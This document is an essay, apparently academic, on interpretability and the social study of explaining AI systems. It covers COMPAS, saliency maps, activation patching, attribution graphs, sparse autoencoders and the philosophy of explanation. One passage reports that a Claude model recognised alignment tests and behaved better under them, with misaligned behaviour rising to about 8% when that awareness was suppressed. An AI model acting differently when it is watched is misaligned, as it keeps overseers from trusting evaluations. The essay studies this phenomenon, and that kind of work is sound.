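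1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Florida data, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistyped 1% of those entries, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one mistake. If the four-rule list had been used instead, Glenn Rodríguez could have checked in a minute whether the mistake on his COMPAS form mattered. Anyone can also see that the first rule treats men and women differently, and a court could decide whether to allow that.

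Rudin says that readable models are often as accurate as black boxes on data that come in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of offences, though many people assume they must be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of the algorithms varied by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped much more, because the team could then correct errors in the data and drop false assumptions about it. She suggests a law that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists.

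That law would probably rule out COMPAS but would not affect a chatbot, because nobody has written a list of rules that can hold a conversation. Rudin argues that researchers can build some kinds of interpretability into programs that classify images, but she accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for them.

Medicine is a difficult case because many diagnoses depend on images. Doctors who use a neural network often get a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the answer. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. A map can show which pixels mattered without showing why they suggest a dog.

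Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, agree that such explanations do not reproduce a model's reasoning, but argue that they do not need to. Experts' explanations of their own judgements often fail to match how they reached those judgements, and people rely on the explanations anyway. The paper's best evidence is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when an AI system highlighted parts of the X-ray than when it gave only its answer. With the highlighting, they were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

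This could happen even if the highlighting were a poor guide to how the network works, because a radiologist can look at the highlighted spot and judge whether it is a lesion. A rejected loan applicant has nothing comparable to look at. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones, and another in which people and AI together did worse with explanations than without them. Their defence is therefore strongest for tasks on which someone has measured a benefit.

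Rudin's examples include a network that used the word "portable" on X-rays, which identified the type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. She writes that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. Post-hoc methods can therefore be good at exposing a fault, as LIME did with "Posting", but they are much less useful for showing that a model has none.

### Changing the activations

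Activation patching is a way to find which parts of a network matter for a particular answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it in six steps, using a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Choose which activations to copy, for example the output of one layer.
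3. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save those activations.
4. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the chosen activations with the saved ones.
5. See how far the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" have changed.
6. Repeat for every other part of interest.

*PatchLens* (2026) adapts the technique for people outside the field. It describes the technique as three runs, because the researcher also needs the model's ordinary answer to the prompt she will alter.

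Suppose the model scores "Rome" 6 points above "Paris" for the Colosseum, and "Paris" 6 points above "Rome" for the Louvre. If "Rome" still leads by 5 points after the researcher patches one layer, that layer carries little of the difference between the prompts. If patching another layer puts "Paris" ahead by 4 points, the result has moved 10 of the 12 points towards the Louvre answer, so that layer holds information about the landmark.

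The parts of a model that a researcher can find depend on the prompts she compares. If she compares a prompt with its Italian translation, she will find the parts that deal with language. If she compares "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of", she will find the parts that select which fact to recall. She will not find parts that do the same thing in both runs, however important they are.

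The researcher also has to decide which way to copy activations. She can copy them from a run that gives the wrong answer into one that gives the right answer, to see whether the answer breaks, or copy them the other way, to see whether the right answer is restored. The two methods can give opposite results if the answer depends on two parts of the model.

| | Spoil only A in a good run | Repair only A in a bad run |
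|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both A and B | The answer fails | The answer still fails |
| Either A or B is enough | The answer survives | The answer recovers |

If a model needs both of two parts to produce the right answer, a researcher who only tries repairing one part at a time may conclude that the part doesn't matter, because the answer stays wrong. If either part is enough, a researcher who only tries damaging one part at a time may make the same mistake, because the answer stays right.

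Heimersheim and Nanda describe cases in which researchers disabled one part of a neural network and another part took over some of its work. In one study, the replacement made up about 70% of the lost effect, so measuring only the damage would have captured about 30% of the original part's contribution.

Patching gives evidence about a model's inside that LIME and Shapley values cannot, but it mostly shows where the network holds particular information. A researcher who knows which layer holds the landmark still does not know how the network gets from the landmark to the city. Her results also apply only to the kinds of prompt she tried.

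### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers have worked out the whole method that one small network uses. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around at 113 as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 50 is 37. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for training. The network quickly got those right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it learned to do the sums it had never seen.

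They found that the network adds by going round a circle. It turns each number a into an angle, which is a/113 of a full turn multiplied by some whole number k. Going round by the angle for a and then by the angle for b gives the angle for a + b, and passing the starting point takes care of the clock. The network scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which reaches its highest value, 1, only when c is the right answer.

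The network needs more than one value of k because, with a single value, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, but with k = 35 it scores −0.99. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores, which gave the right answer a much higher total than any other.

Nanda and colleagues tested this description by removing frequencies from the network. Its performance fell to chance without the five frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed the other 95% instead. A formula made from the five cosines also accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. All the weights had been visible from the start, but none of them is labeled as part of a circle. The circle is a description that a person can use, and the results of these removals are a good reason to believe it.

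Other networks may add differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites research in which networks trained under different settings learned different methods for the same sums. How training produces the circles was still a research question in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026).

The problem was also unusually convenient to study. Unlike researchers who study large language models, the researchers here knew the right answer to every sum, could try every possible input, and had only one layer to examine.

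### Tracing an answer through a language model

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing single answers through a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used it on a range of tasks in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The units in a language model are hard to label because one unit often does several unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model, which imitates what Claude's layers do but uses 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so they call one that responds to passages about Texas a Texas feature.

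The imitation is not exact, so the researchers add error nodes to make up the difference. If Claude's layer produces 10 at some point and the features supply only 8, the error node is worth 2. The totals then agree for the prompt they are studying, but nobody can say what an error node means. The researchers also copy Claude's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the words before it, from the original model without explaining them. Then they draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each feature contributed to the next ones and to the answer. They leave out the weakest connections and group similar features by hand.

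Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas. They traced how features inside the model influenced one another and the answer, and mapped these influences in an attribution graph. The graph showed that Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed some shortcut reasoning alongside these steps.

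The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed the activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude gave the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

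Rudin's objection applies here too, because the replacement model is a surrogate and must be wrong somewhere. The error nodes at least record how far the replacement is from the original model on each prompt. The replacement also has to imitate the original's intermediate layers, whereas LIME's surrogate has to match only the final answers.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough personal judgement, and they chose the prompts themselves. The cases they published are successes, and even in those they think they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They describe their diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

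The researchers labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of their interventions, which made it harder to fit their explanation to the results. But some of their checks on internal features could not have failed, because the technique holds earlier activations at values the researchers set. They therefore put most weight on changes in Claude's answers, such as a change to "Sacramento".

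### The turn to practical aims

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, went on to run the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. By July 2025, when the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda had stopped hoping that researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models. He still thought it would help to identify most of a model's concepts most of the time and fill the gaps with other safety methods.

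Later that year, his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering, which still felt far out of reach. It would work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress with proxy tasks. A proxy task has a clear result, and success on it should make researchers more confident that they are getting closer to their real goal.

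The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into readable features, and judged them largely by how accurately the features could rebuild the original activations. Looking back, the researchers could not interpret a smaller error, because nobody could say how small it had to be. They learned more from practical tests, which mostly contradicted their prediction that detectors built from these features would cope better with unfamiliar data.

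Their main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests. But the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in its activations that correlated with this awareness. When they subtracted the pattern while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

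This method can work even when a model does not mention that it has recognised a test, but the 8% is uncertain. The subtraction removed only part of the awareness, so the true rate may be higher. Subtracting a pattern can also disturb other behaviour, which could push the rate in either direction. A careful tester would also subtract unrelated patterns of the same size to see how much of the change came from the disturbance alone.

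The researchers did not need to know how Claude recognises a test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed out that this simple subtraction had worked better than more complex methods. His team accepts that its new approach goes beyond mechanistic interpretability and does not much care what people call it.

Some researchers think the team is giving up too much. In reply to the announcement, one reader wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from discoveries like theirs. A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, complains that interpretability now has to compete with methods that take fewer resources and never look inside the model. If only measured gains count, the work that continues will be whatever outperforms those methods,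 whether or not anyone understands the model better.

The Sonnet 4.5 case partly answers this, because looking inside the model revealed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed. But the subtraction does not explain why the model behaves worse when nobody is testing it, which an engineer trying to fix the problem would also want to know.

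## What science studies examines in machine learning

Scholars who use "black box" in the settlement sense study how people chose a network's training data and decided what counts as a right answer. They also study the tools that researchers trust to examine the finished network. Patching, subtraction and attribution graphs start from the finished network, and its weights do not show who made the earlier choices or who objected.

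### Who labelled the data

Many programs learn from examples that people have labelled. To train a program to spot hateful tweets, someone first reads a few thousand tweets and marks each one as hateful or harmless. Researchers call the marked tweets a "gold standard" and count the program as right whenever its output matches the label.

Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, wrote that machine-learning researchers routinely black-box the making of this standard. They explained that they meant the term in what amounts to the settlement sense, not the complexity sense usual in interpretability research. Their example was the mass spectrometer that Latour and Woolgar's chemists trusted. This kind of black box can open without anyone touching the machine. If the spectrometer gives a bizarre result, the chemists start to wonder whether the machine is faulty or the theory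 is wrong, and they no longer take the machine for granted.

Geiger and colleagues wanted to know "who gets to be skeptical about data and who is obligated to suspend disbelief", though they did not think black-boxing was bad in itself. A reader can be sceptical about labels only if the paper explains how people made them, so the team read 164 papers, most of them preprints, that used machine learning on tweets. In 74 of them, the researchers had obtained new labels from people.

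| What the paper reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the labelling | 56 of 74 | 76% |
| How many people did it | 41 of 74 | 55% |
| Whether several people labelled the same tweets | 40 of 74 | 54% |
| Definitions or examples that the labellers received | 32 of 74 | 43% |
| Training with feedback for the labellers | 11 of 74 | 15% |
| A link to the labelled data | 8 of 74 | 11% |
| Pay, where online pieceworkers did the labelling | 0 of 11 | 0% |

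In 37 papers, more than one person had labelled at least some of the same items, and 26 of those papers reported how often the labellers agreed.

A paper that doesn't mention definitions may still have used them, and papers about Twitter may not be typical of the field. But the team's own experience suggests that the missing details matter. Five students independently answered the same questions about each paper. In the first round, all five agreed only 67% of the time on average, and only 38% of the time on one question. After the team revised its instructions and checked every paper again, the average rose to 85%. The questions were mostly about what a paper said, which seems easier to judge than whether a tweet is hateful.

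Suppose a program for detecting hate speech matches its gold-standard human labels on 90% of tweets, but a second group of labellers would have marked a fifth of those tweets differently. The 90% then partly measures how well the program imitates the first group. A mechanistic interpretability researcher could trace every step inside the program without learning that the first group was three students who labelled the tweets in an afternoon, with no written definition of hate.

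### Studying an algorithm without its code

Other scholars study what happens around a program once people start to use it. Christin (2020), in *The ethnographer and the algorithm*, recommends ethnography, in which a researcher spends months among the people concerned, watching and interviewing them. Christin, a sociologist, has worked this way in newsrooms and criminal courts. Burrell describes three forms of opacity, and Christin adds a fourth, the size of the program. For example, Google's services run on more than 2 billion lines of code, so even the programmers often cannot tell which part produced a particular result.

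Christin argues that calling an algorithm a black box is "not a neutral choice", because it separates the technology from the people around it. She prefers to study how the two come to depend on each other, an idea she takes from the French sociologist Michel Callon. Callon studied marine biologists who tried to cultivate scallops in the bay of St Brieuc in the 1970s. They needed the fishermen to stop fishing there and the larvae to attach themselves to collectors in the water. Both happened at first, but later larvae failed to grow, the fishermen went back to work, and the project collapsed. Callon treated the scallops and the fishermen alike, as parties whose cooperation the biologists had to win.

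She proposes three ways of studying algorithms:

- Refraction: watch how a program's effects change with its setting. Many newsrooms use software that counts readers in real time. Some journalists Christin studied in the United States and France dismissed the figures as "vanity metrics", while others welcomed them as democratic feedback.
- Comparison: study similar programs in different institutions. Police officers and court staff both feared that predictive software would be used to watch them or replace them. But the police did not find their programs especially opaque, while lawyers and judges often found their risk scores mysterious.
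- Triangulation: use algorithms as research tools, for example by entering the names of people in the study into a platform and looking at what else it brings up.

Christin and Sarah Brayne partly explained the difference between police and courts by how each is organised. Police departments have a strict hierarchy, so managers can insist that officers use a program. Courts are looser, especially where judges are elected. Nobody could have learned this by reading the code. Christin also says that comparison can help explain a program's inner workings, however secret they are. But her example shows only a difference in purpose, since police programs collect data over time while court programs sort people into categories. Glenn Rodríguez could not have found out how much one answer counted towards his COMPAS score by spending time in a courthouse.

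The anthropologist Nick Seaver, in *Algorithms as culture* (2017), questions whether there is a single algorithm to find. *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique* (Carrigan, 2019) summarises Seaver's fieldwork at a music recommendation software company, where people used "algorithm" loosely for various properties of the whole system. Seaver concludes that an algorithm is "multiple", differing according to what people do with it. He therefore recommends "scavenging", which means collecting patent applications, press releases, mailing-list arguments and off-the-record conversations with engineers. He also warns against treating a company as one person, since the engineers and the intern who writes its social media posts may disagree.

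Studying the people who build a program is useful when they keep adjusting it. An engineer at one music recommendation company judged his playlist program by listening to what it played. If he liked the result, he asked a teammate to listen, then the rest of the company, and then the company tested it on some of its users. Someone reading the code could find the settings he ended up with, but not that they came from a few colleagues' taste.

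Seaver also criticises audits, which test a program from outside, as ProPublica tested COMPAS. He says auditors help make the program a black box by treating its inside as unknowable, though he accepts that they are responding to secrecy that others created. The COMPAS audit fits his criticism poorly, because the journalists worked without the formula when they could not get it, and their results made more people ask what was in it.

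### Pictures that looked like explanations

Interpretability methods are instruments too, and people can come to rely on them as Pinch's physicists relied on chart recorders. This happened first with the highlighted images called saliency maps. Researchers often judged a map by its appearance, so if a network labelled a photograph "bird" and the map outlined a bird, the method seemed to work.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps in two ways that did not depend on how the maps looked. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Second, they trained a network on pictures with randomly assigned labels. Such a network has learned nothing about what the pictures show,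 so its map should not pick out the parts that identify a bird.

Some methods produced much the same map anyway. Adebayo and colleagues compared them to an edge detector, a simple program that marks where neighbouring pixels differ and needs no network. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. It also shows maps for a handwritten 0 from a network that did no better than guessing, and many of these maps look like sensible explanations.

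One method maps each pixel's importance by multiplying a measure of its influence on the network's output by its brightness. In a picture of a pale bird on a black background, the background pixels have a brightness of 0, so the map is 0 there whatever the network has learned. The bird's outline therefore appears even when the influence numbers are random, as an example in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) shows. People who looked at such maps recognized the bird themselves and credited the network with recognizing it.

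*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) then disputed these tests, arguing that some of the failures may have come from the tasks Adebayo and colleagues had chosen rather than the saliency methods.

### How researchers came to trust sparse autoencoders

Single units in language models are also hard to label. At each layer, Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B represents a word as a list of 2,304 numbers, though it presumably tracks far more than 2,304 topics, places and points of grammar. Many researchers think the model has a separate pattern of numbers for each of these and adds up the patterns that apply to the current word. This idea, called superposition, would explain the difficulty.

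A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo the addition. Its first half turns the activations x into a much longer list, z, in which nearly every entry is 0. Its second half multiplies each remaining entry by a learned pattern and adds up the results to get x̂, a copy of the original activations. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

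The first part is the error in the copy. The second penalises the autoencoder for using many or large entries, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the activations are two numbers, 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has learned the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild (3, 4) exactly by adding 3 of the first pattern and 4 of the second, or by using 5 of the third alone. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second, even though the model may have added two separate things together. The penalty reflects the designers' assumption that models use few patterns at a time.

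A full-sized autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B can have 73,728 patterns, or features, which is too many to label by hand. Instead, a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A second language model uses the description to guess which other passages activate the feature. The feature's readability score is the share of guesses that are correct. If half of the passages activate the feature, random guessing would score 0.5.

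Two 2023 studies made sparse autoencoders popular. One was *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. In the other, Anthropic researchers found separate features for things like DNA sequences and legal terms in a one-layer model, and confirmed that the trained model's features scored clearly better than those from a model with random weights. Researchers then built autoencoders for much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling up the method as one of its two main goals in a progress update.

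Latour and Woolgar's account of how scientists drop qualifications fits the wording of later papers. In 2024, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, said that recent work had found sparse autoencoders to be "an effective technique" for discovering interpretable features. In 2025, *Beyond Black Boxes* applied one to a model of brain recordings "to impose interpretability on the latent representations", as though the tool supplied interpretability.

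### Readable features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a test much like the one for saliency maps. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They made copies of the models with random weights, trained autoencoders on the activations of both the trained and random models, and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. For the largest model, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained one.

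In a control, the researchers kept the trained weights but gave every word a new random list of numbers each time it appeared. The scores fell to about chance, which suggests that the readable features depended on each word having the same numbers every time. A network with random weights normally still receives the same numbers whenever it reads the word "serendipitous", so its activations tend to have something in common each time. An autoencoder can pick up this regularity, which was already in the text, and anyone who reads the description "the word serendipitous" can predict when the feature will be active.

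Heap and colleagues also measured whether each feature responded to one word or to many. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented ideas, but in random models they did not. Heap and colleagues therefore claimed only that the usual scores cannot show that autoencoders find something in trained models, not that autoencoders find nothing. The earlier check on a one-layer model may well have been sound for that model. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, small random networks also scored relatively poorly, and the gap between random and trained networks narrowed as the networks grew.

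### Trying the features on practical tasks

A readable feature could still be useless. In 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, including Smith and Rajamanoharan, tested whether autoencoders could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot, even when the user disguised the request with a "jailbreak", wording meant to get round the model's refusals.

The team compared detectors built from autoencoder features with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of all the activations with weights learned from labelled examples. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on new jailbreaks. The team had wrongly predicted that the feature-based detectors would handle unfamiliar data better, reasoning that a probe using thousands of numbers has more chances to learn accidental quirks of its training data. A detector using one feature could not learn even the training examples. A detector using about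 20 features learned those but did clearly worse than the probe on new jailbreaks, and further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe using the autoencoder's copy of the activations also did worse than one using the originals, so the copy had apparently lost some relevant information.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match autoencoders even on tasks where the autoencoders had at first looked promising. The researchers, who had wanted the autoencoders to perform better, wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that they were repeatedly "initially tricked by promising results" until they looked harder for a good method to compare with. They also noted in the 2025 paper that others had published few negative results before.

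Smith's team stopped prioritizing basic research on autoencoders. They said the method had some use but doubted that it would transform interpretability, and they speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They also left open what had gone wrong. The autoencoder may have missed a concept that the model uses, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent to find.

### The dispute in 2026

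Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations made by adding up a few of 3,200 known patterns, some common and some rare. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the patterns, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can evidently reproduce activations fairly well without finding the patterns that make them up.

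On real models, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. One version had to keep each pattern close to its random start, and its features scored 0.88 for readability, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. It also did as well as the trained one in a test that edits a model's facts, for instance by making it place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The paper presents this as a match between trained and random features, which is a little too strong, because this version could still learn a good deal. A pattern that must keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction. When the patterns could not move at all, the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62.

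Defenders of the method can cite that gap, and also the finding that the most successful kind of autoencoder found 99.9% of the artificial patterns when all of them were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict against autoencoders. They did not test transcoders, the related tool behind Anthropic's attribution graphs. The makers of those graphs also tested their features on Claude itself. Smith and colleagues were more pessimistic and doubted that transcoders would transform the field either.

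Defenders can also argue that detecting something already known is the wrong use of the method. Smith and colleagues found autoencoders helpful for noticing unexpected problems. Their harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, and they saw from the features that the two sets differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. A detector could have learned to look for brackets rather than harmfulness, so the team removed these differences. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could reveal such problems about as well.

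Researchers still do not agree on how to tell whether an autoencoder's features are the ones its model uses, and two papers from May 2026 report problems with both the autoencoders and the tests used to evaluate them. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, show theoretically that different training runs are likely to produce different sets of features, which researchers already knew informally, and propose a more stable design. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests, which he had helped to create. On two of its measures, autoencoders could score worse the longer they trained, and he advises researchers to stop using both. He also trained four similar designs three times each, and on many measures a different design scored best in each round. The most reliable measure, based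 on Kantamneni and colleagues' work, used 113 sets of labelled data instead of five, but even it had trouble distinguishing similar designs.

### What the sociological sense adds

Chanin describes how such measures steer research. Someone makes a small change to the design and reports a better score, and others build on the design that scored best. If the scores are mostly noise, that design may have won by chance. A sociologist could ask who chose the measures, and whether negative results were scarce before 2025 because little had failed or because researchers were reluctant to publish failures. Smith and colleagues' suspicion that the field had invested too much is also a claim about people and money, and interviews and grant records would be better evidence for it than another benchmark.

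The case also resembles MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which committed users were more confident than the people who produced the figures. Smith and colleagues' team had built and released a large collection of autoencoders, and Chanin had helped to build the tests, yet both became prominent doubters of the method. The brain-recording study adopted the existing method and treated it as ready to use. One study cannot establish a pattern, but a survey of people who use autoencoders in other fields could.

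The tests of autoencoders also contain black boxes. A readability score relies on a language model's judgement, and a probing test relies on labels that people made or, as with the harmful requests, on the collection each item came from. Geiger and colleagues' questions about tweets therefore apply to the data that interpretability researchers use to check their tools. The brackets are a small example of what can turn up in such data.

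A historian who knew everyone's reasons for trusting autoencoders in 2024 would still have had to randomise the weights, as Heap and colleagues did, to learn how uninformative the readability scores were. Researchers would have come to trust the method in much the same way if the scores had been sound. Reopening the question did not require a sociologist either. The method became popular in 2023, and by early 2025 its own users were publishing the case against it. Rajamanoharan, Conmy, Smith and Nanda all worked on both the 2024 paper that called the method effective and the negative results a year later. The arguments on both sides are in print, so there is no forgotten dispute for a historian to recover.

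The labels on the tweets are a good subject for science studies. Eighteen of the 74 papers do not identify who labeled the tweets, and that information may now survive only in old emails.

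## What counts as an adequate explanation

A researcher who traces every step by which a program marks a tweet as hateful has explained something about the program. So has a sociologist who finds out who labelled the tweets it learned from. The black-box metaphor favours the researcher, because the obvious thing to do with a closed box is to open it. Spelled out, the metaphor suggests an argument:

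1. What explains a system's behaviour lies inside it.
2. Opening the system reveals one explanation.
3. Seeing that explanation is understanding the system.

So an adequate explanation is a disclosure of the inside.

Hardly anyone makes the whole argument, but parts of it have supporters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks "contain implicit explanations which can be extracted and understood". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, quote researchers who are looking for "the true, disentangled features" of a model, as if there were one correct list. If any of the argument's three steps is false, someone could disclose everything inside a model and still not have explained it.

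### Whether the explanation lies inside

Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, think that talk of black boxes rests on two assumptions about politics. One is that whatever matters politically about an algorithm is inside it, in its code, weights or training data. The other is that the algorithm is a separate thing that acts on people from outside. Anyone who accepts both will think that people who cannot see inside an algorithm are politically powerless, and that letting them see inside is the main remedy. Murphy and Largacha-Martinez (2024), in *Black Boxes that Curtail Human Flourishing are no Longer Available for Use*, also blame a philosophical habit for making algorithms look remote from people.

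Longo and Kudina argue that expecting to find an algorithm's political meaning in its source code is a category mistake, a term they take from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle imagined a visitor to Oxford who tours the colleges and libraries and then asks to see the university, as though it were another building. Explaining how a program works doesn't settle what is at stake in using it, or the reverse.

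They point to drivers who learn to manipulate surge pricing, the system that raises fares when cars are scarce, without seeing Uber's code. In 2019, drivers at Reagan National Airport near Washington switched off their apps at the same moment, so the software registered a shortage and raised the price. The drivers then switched the apps back on.

Their main case is people who ask a chatbot to describe them. One blogger, Adam Chandler, asked ChatGPT to describe him based on all their conversations and found that the result "sounded like me without being about me". On Reddit, where users compared their descriptions, one joked that "empathetic, thoughtful, occasionally self-critical" fitted basically everyone on the site. These users didn't need the chatbot's weights to learn that it gives many people much the same compliments, because they could compare its answers.

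The charge of a category mistake fits someone who thinks that publishing code settles a political question, but not Glenn Rodríguez, who needed part of the COMPAS formula to contest a parole decision. Even when two questions are different, the answer to one can be evidence about the other. Longo and Kudina's practical advice allows for this, since they want policymakers to study how people use AI systems alongside audits of models and data.

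Their argument is about political meaning, so it doesn't count against a researcher who wants to know how a model reaches its answers. Mechanistic interpretability researchers also have a reply to anyone who extends it that far. Williams and colleagues report that a common motive for mechanistic interpretability is that many different methods can perform the same task, so a model's success does not show which one it uses. For example, a pupil who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column gets 58 − 32 right, because 5 − 3 is 2 and 8 − 2 is 6, which makes 26. She also gets 26 for 52 − 38, where the answer is 14. If a teacher sets only problems like the first, this pupil will get perfect marks, and she will differ from a pupil who understands subtraction only in the method she uses in her head.

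Behaviour can provide evidence of the internal difference. The teacher could set 52 − 38 and recognise the method from the mistake. Similarly, LIME showed that a program was using the word "Posting" to identify atheists, without examining any weights. Williams and colleagues therefore think that researchers exaggerate the contrast between studying mechanisms and studying behaviour, and they recommend close study of odd cases and patterns of failure, which can reveal a particular method. Internal evidence is harder to replace when nobody can set a question that would reveal the method. A tester cannot easily do so for a model that recognises tests, and a hospital whose scans all come from one machine may never see the scan that would reveal how its software works.

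Some of the explanation may also lie outside the model. Someone with access to the newsgroup program's weights could have found that the word "Posting" had a large weight, but the reason for it was in the training messages. A complete account of what a finished model does with its input can still leave out why the model came to do it.

### Whether there is only one explanation to find

Two logic circuits with different wiring can behave identically, and looking inside shows the difference. It is harder to tell whether a single network can have more than one correct explanation even when all its parts are visible. Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested this in 2025 on networks small enough that they could try every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on simple logical functions, such as "either but not both", and looked for circuits. Here, a circuit is a set of parts and connections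 within a network that reproduces the network's answers on its own.

The researchers searched for explanations in two ways. The first was to find circuits in the network and then work out which logical steps each could be carrying out. The second was to start with a possible algorithm and look for places in the network whose values tracked its steps. In a network trained on "either but not both", the first method found 85 circuits that got every answer right, with an average of more than 500 possible interpretations each. The second also found several fits, and a single algorithm could fit in more than one place.

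One mechanism can have two interpretations. Suppose an electronic part outputs 5 volts when both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 volts means "true" | If 0 volts means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | false, true → false | true, false → true |
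| 0 | 0 | 0 | false, false → false | true, true → true |

The same circuit can be read as an AND gate if 5 volts means "true" or as an OR gate if 0 volts does, and knowing all its voltages doesn't settle which reading to use. A computer's designer decides what the voltages stand for, but nobody decided what the intermediate values in a trained network stand for. An interpreter can therefore assign them any meanings that give the right final answer, and the number of possible assignments multiplies with each unit.

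These two interpretations are harmless, because each is a translation of the other. Rival circuits are more troubling, because they attribute the computation to different parts of the network. But a network trained on a single logical function may be a special case, and three papers from 2026 report searches for rival circuits in language models.

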